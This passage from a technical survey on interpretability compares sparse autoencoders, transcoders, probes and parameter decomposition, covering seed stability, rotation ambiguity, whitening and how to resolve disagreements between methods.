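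Brzozowski and Chung (2026) propose a competing remedy in *Aligned Training*, which is to force the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1 throughout training. In ordinary SAEs, this inner product is close to zero for many latents, and those latents tend to be hard to interpret and to have no close match in another SAE. The constraint nearly eliminated dead latents, improved reconstruction and made dictionaries from different seeds more similar on Gemma 2 2B. If the similarity average includes dead latents, eliminating them could account for part of the gain in similarity.

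The constraint doesn't rule out tiling. In the PC1 example, each tile's encoder can be $v$, which has an inner product of only 0.5 with that tile's decoder direction. Adding $0.58u$ to the encoder of $d_+$ and subtracting it from that of $d_-$ raises both inner products to 1 without changing how either tile responds to PC1.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary from latents that had recurred across runs. They pooled the latents of several runs, removed near-duplicates, used the 16,384 most stable ones to initialize a new SAE, and trained it briefly. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and performed comparably on SAEBench. The method requires several full training runs, though a modest number was enough. During the final training, some latents moved towards less stable directions, so those directions must help with reconstruction.

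### What a recurring latent proves

When a latent recurs in independently started runs, its direction depends more on the activations and the training objective than on the seed. Checking for recurrence can expose a failure that automated interpretability misses. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the latents were stable across runs, although many of their descriptions still scored well.

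A training objective that rewards the wrong latent will reward it in every run. The "starts with S" latent should therefore fail to fire on "snake" each time, and the blended directions that hedging produces should also recur. A latent that recurs is less likely to be an accident of the random seed, but recurrence can't show that it matches a feature the model uses.

A decoder match doesn't guarantee that two latents do the same thing, because they may be active on different tokens. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution at one layer, separately removed the contribution of its match from another run, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.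 Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE with random decoder directions.

The usual threshold of 0.7 is too low to predict success on such a test. At the layer itself, the relative squared difference between the two contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' values across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the latents are equally strong and always active together, so that $r$ and $\rho$ are both 1, a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives a difference of 0.6. Getting down to 0.25 takes a cosine of at least 0.875. This calculation needs no run through the later layers, and it predicted the result of the full test correctly for at least 98.7% of matched pairs in each setting. An analyst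 who wants to carry a finding from one SAE to another can therefore use it to screen the matches, then repeat the intervention on those that pass.

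## Comparing extraction methods that disagree

Unlike two training runs of the same SAE design, SAEs, transcoders and probes have different objectives, so their units can differ even when each has been trained well. If two methods reconstruct the activations equally well, comparing their reconstruction scores can't show which method's units are right.

### Equal reconstructions, different units

The simplest case is an autoencoder without any nonlinearity. Its decoder $W$ has perpendicular columns of length 1, and its code $z$ gives the amount of each column to add. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, point out that rotating the columns with a matrix $Q$ and counter-rotating the code leaves every reconstruction the same:

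$$(WQ)(Q^\top z) = Wz$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for whether a text is French and one for whether it is legal. The table shows the codes before and after a 45-degree rotation.

| Text | Original code | Rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| French novel | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| English contract | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| French contract | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| English novel | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

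Both codes reconstruct all four texts exactly. But the first rotated coordinate has the same value for a French novel and an English contract, and the second has the same value for a French contract and an English novel, so neither coordinate alone detects French. A linear probe on both can still recover it exactly, as 0.71 times the first minus 0.71 times the second.

Something similar can happen in real SAEs. Gupte and colleagues trained Pythia-160M for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, and adapted the original SAE to each new generation. Adaptation restored most of the reconstruction quality, and probes that read all the latents also recovered, but probes limited to the few best latents still performed worse than in a control model trained on real text. In Gemma 2 2B the effect varied by layer. This is compatible with the argument, which shows only that information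 can spread out in this way.

Sparsity restricts the choice of units. On a French novel or an English contract, the original code has one active coordinate and the rotated code has two, with absolute values that add up to 1.41 instead of 1. (Latents can't be negative, so an SAE would need a third latent for the negative value, but the sum would be the same.) On a French contract, the rotated code has one active coordinate and the original has two, with sums of 1.41 and 2. The average L1 penalty is therefore lower for the rotated code when French contracts make up more than 41% of the texts that are French, legal or both. So the units that sparsity selects depend on how often the two properties occur together in the text, even if the model uses them in the same way throughout.

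Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, found the same weakness in a simulation. They mixed two sparse sources and scored about a million candidate dictionaries for sparsity and for agreement with the true one. The sparsest dictionaries were not the most accurate. Korznikov and colleagues also found that methods with the same L0 target gave different results in synthetic tests, where TopK recovered nearly every feature and BatchTopK almost none.

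### The geometry each SAE design assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where a latent can be active and shows that different SAE designs suit concepts arranged in different ways. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK latents compete with one another, which lets them separate concepts by angle. But TopK fixes L0, so it works best when all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions.

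Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative called SpaDE, in which a latent's value depends on the distance between the activation and a learned point. The values always add up to 1, so the reconstruction stays within a bounded region, whereas a standard SAE can extend its directions without limit. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as the difference between treating concepts as points and treating them as directions.

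In one test, clusters of points in a plane stood for concepts. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate. Their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin that no flat boundary could isolate. A latent that is active on this cluster and on two others of equal size would score exactly 0.5, because its recall is 1 and its precision is one third.

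On five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions.

The designs also found different units in the vision model DINOv2. With 200 latents and images from ten classes, SpaDE had latents that matched four classes perfectly, including tench and French horn. Latents in the other three designs were often active together across classes. These tests favour SpaDE, though, because both the clusters and the image classes are mutually exclusive. Features in text often occur together, and a method based on regions could need a separate point for each common combination.

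### Training on the model's output

Squared error does not measure what the model uses. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) therefore trained SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the spliced model's. In a second version, they added the squared error at all later layers, so that the spliced model would also compute its answer in a similar way to the original. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that increase the model's loss by similar amounts when spliced in.

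| Trained to match | L0 | Live latents | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training to match only the output took the fewest active latents, but two seeds produced quite different latents, even more so than with ordinary training. Beyond the first position, the reconstructions averaged only 31% of the original activation's length, though later layers can partly correct for this because they normalise their input. The version that also matched later layers was consistent between seeds. Many of its latents resembled those of the standard SAE, but a separate group pointed in very different directions.

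The clearest difference was at layer 10. On a map that placed similar decoder directions close together, one region contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only 2 from the SAE trained on the output and later layers. The directions in this region pointed partly away from PC1. Braun and colleagues replaced the PC1 component at every position after the first with a value from other text. The KL divergence was only 0.01, lower than for any other leading component they tested. The standard SAE therefore used hundreds of latents in a region shaped by a component that hardly affects GPT-2's predictions after the first position.

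At layer 6, the standard SAE also had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by" and "issued by", while the SAE trained on the output and later layers had broader ones. But training on the output didn't always give broader latents. In another region, the SAE trained this way had 48 latents, mostly for the marker between documents, while the standard SAE had 2.

When an SAE is trained directly to reduce the excess loss from splicing it into the language model, a low excess loss is weaker evidence of good units. The excess loss can even fall without any change to the latents. Engels's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), describes freezing an SAE and fine-tuning the language model around it, which cut the excess loss by 30–55%.

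### Whitening the activations

Whitening the activations before they enter the SAE reduces the influence of directions like PC1. In the two-source simulation, it made the sparsest dictionaries agree with the true one.

Sarawatula and Klindt also trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. They converted the whitened reconstructions back to the original scale before computing the error. For TopK SAEs, whitening lowered variance explained from 83.7% to 79.4% on average, but raised the accuracy of probes on the single best latent from 75.4% to 80.9%. ReLU SAEs changed by similar amounts. They also improved on SCR and TPP, but those two measures probably deserve little weight, given Chanin's tests.

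Whitening is linear and reversible, so it adds no information about the text. An ordinary SAE could learn nearly the same decomposition by adjusting its weights, but training evidently leads it to a different one. Sarawatula and Klindt acknowledge that whitening gives low-variance directions equal importance, even though some of these may be noise.

### Transcoders

A transcoder takes an MLP's input, so it can separate cases that an SAE trained on the MLP's output can't. For example, if the MLP writes the same vector after a question mark and after a French word, the SAE will activate the same latents in both cases, while the transcoder can have a separate latent for each.

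Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose units they knew, to find out which method gets closer to the real units. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the 8 strongest active on each token, so its output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret, with an automated interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

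An SAE and a transcoder were trained on the middle layer, both with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and its closest match was 0.47 for the SAE and 0.71 for the transcoder. The transcoder also had about a quarter of the SAE's squared error. It still did better with different L0 values and with BatchTopK or Matryoshka designs.

This comparison favours the transcoder because the model's MLP, unlike an ordinary MLP, has the same mathematical form as a transcoder. Even with that advantage, the transcoder's average cosine of 0.71 barely passes the usual threshold for a match. Its squared error was only about 1%, so a very accurate prediction of the layer's output was not enough to determine the neurons that produced it.

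*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that, on ordinary language models, transcoders get higher interpretability scores than SAEs with the same reconstruction loss. Sparse probing is less suited to transcoders because methods score better on it when they keep all the information in an activation, and a transcoder needs only what the layer uses. Which method appears better can therefore depend on the test.

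### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more practical by dividing each weight matrix into simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top = UV^\top$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's own weight matrices. Each piece measures how much of the input lies along $v_c$ and writes that amount along $u_c$. The rotation problem applies again, because $(UQ)(VQ)^\top$ is the same matrix as $UV^\top$. Requiring the pieces to add up to $W$ therefore doesn't determine what the pieces are.

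These methods narrow the choice by also requiring that each input use as few pieces as possible. Suppose one piece processes French and another processes legal text. On a French novel, removing the legal piece doesn't change the model's output. After a 45-degree rotation, both pieces respond to the novel, and removing either one changes the output.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The output must stay the same whether the unneeded pieces are present, absent or partly removed, and training searches for the combinations that change the output most. This should discourage feature splitting, because if two pieces did nearly the same job, leaving the second in place would add its output to the first's.

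On the same model, this method produced less splitting than transcoders and a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, with comparable interpretability. It also found units in the attention layers that span several attention heads. Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces it produced to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. These results are promising, but the method was compared with transcoders, not a residual-stream SAE, and the model is far smaller than those in practical use.

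The two approaches overlap. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) learns activation features and weight pieces together, and argues that a transcoder is a special case of its method.

### When a probe finds what no latent carries

Supervised probes start from labelled examples, so they can test whether an SAE has a usable latent for a known concept. The results for SAEs have been mostly negative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes across 113 datasets, in conditions chosen because a dictionary of concepts might help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a selection of other methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also helped to find spurious correlations and poor-quality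 datasets, but simple methods without an SAE did about as well.

Later in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training set. Linear probes on the original activations were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. About 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse on those prompts, so the SAE had both spread the relevant information over many latents and lost some of it.

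A probe's direction may match no single latent because the SAE spreads the concept over many latents or because it has missed the concept, and these problems call for different remedies. If the direction is an equal mixture of 20 perpendicular decoder directions, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.22. A search for a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 would find nothing, even though the dictionary represents the concept perfectly. An analyst can tell the cases apart by training the same probe on the reconstruction and on the reconstruction error. If it works on the reconstruction, the concept is present and the analyst should look for a group of latents. If it works only on the error, the SAE has missed the concept, and a larger or specialised dictionary may help.

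A third possibility is that the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. The probe may have learned something that only correlates with the label, such as the length of harmful prompts. A direct test is to move activations along the probe's direction and check whether the model's answers change. If they don't, a missing latent matters less for explaining the model's behaviour.

Probes can't replace SAEs for discovering unexpected structure, because someone has to choose a probe's label first. In his thesis, Engels describes an SAE-based search that found circular representations of weekdays and months without labels for them. The probing results are therefore strong evidence against using an SAE latent as a detector when good labels are available, but weaker evidence against using SAEs to generate hypotheses.

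### Working through a disagreement

When two methods applied to the same layer give different units for one property, the analyst should compare them on the same tokens and at similar L0 values. Running each method again with a second seed shows how much disagreement arises without changing the method.

1. **Compare subspaces.** Take the $k$ units from each method that are most closely related to the property, making sure that no unit is a combination of the others. Let the columns of $B_1$ and $B_2$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span each group's decoder directions. Their overlap is

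$$\frac{1}{k}\,\|B_1^\top B_2\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about $k/n$ for random ones in $n$ dimensions. For 20 latents in Gemma 2 2B, chance is about 0.9%. In the rotation example the overlap is 1, although no two directions have a cosine above 0.71. Groups of unrelated latents from the same dictionaries provide a stricter baseline than random directions.

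2. **Swap the matched units.** Subtract one unit's contribution from the activation, add its counterpart's contribution, run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence. If the subspaces match but the directions don't, swap the whole group. On the French novel, exchanging only the first unit replaces (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. Exchanging both units leaves no error.

3. **Test an intervention that neither method was fitted to.** For example, use each method's units to change a city's country in the model's answers without changing its language. Choose the units on one set of cities and test them on another. KL divergence on ordinary text would be a poor final test for an SAE trained on the output, because it was the training objective.

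If the subspaces agree and swapping the groups hardly changes the output, the methods have recovered the same information in different coordinates. The intervention can then show which coordinates are more useful. If the subspaces differ and only one method correctly predicts the effect of the intervention, that is good evidence for its units. If both predict it correctly, the model may represent the property in more than one place, in which case removing both sets of units should have a larger effect than removing either alone.

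### One right decomposition or several useful ones

On the realist reading, the model computes its answers in one particular way, so at most one of two conflicting decompositions can be fully right. The best argument for this comes from the model's nonlinear steps. In a purely linear network, nothing distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones. But if a later neuron activates only when the French coordinate exceeds a threshold, that direction has a different role in the computation from its neighbours, and a dictionary without it describes one operation as a combination of two. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives a related reason for studying weights, namely that training may write mechanisms directly into them. Bushnaq and colleagues are more cautious about whether networks beyond toy models have such "ground truth" mechanisms. Engels interprets the probing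 results in realist terms, as a sign that SAEs may not capture the model's true ontology.

On the pragmatic reading, a decomposition is good if it works for its purpose. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in 2025 and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems it wants to solve. Nanda's talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being evaluated, in which the simple method of adding a direction to the activations worked better than complex methods. The best argument for the pragmatic reading is that researchers can measure performance on a task, while nobody has a full list of a real model's features to compare a dictionary with. There may also be no single finest level of description. For example, two coordinates and seven latents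 can both describe the circle of weekdays, and each is more convenient for some purposes.

If a method had found the right decomposition, its units should do well on many unrelated interventions. So far, each method's advantages depend on the test. Whitening improves probing but increases the model's loss when the reconstruction is spliced in, and transcoders improve interpretability but not sparse probing. For now, this supports choosing a method by its purpose. It is only weak evidence against realism, because imperfect approximations to one right decomposition could also have different strengths. Models with known units, such as the Sparse Transformer, allow a more direct test of whether the dictionary closest to the true units also does best across unrelated interventions.
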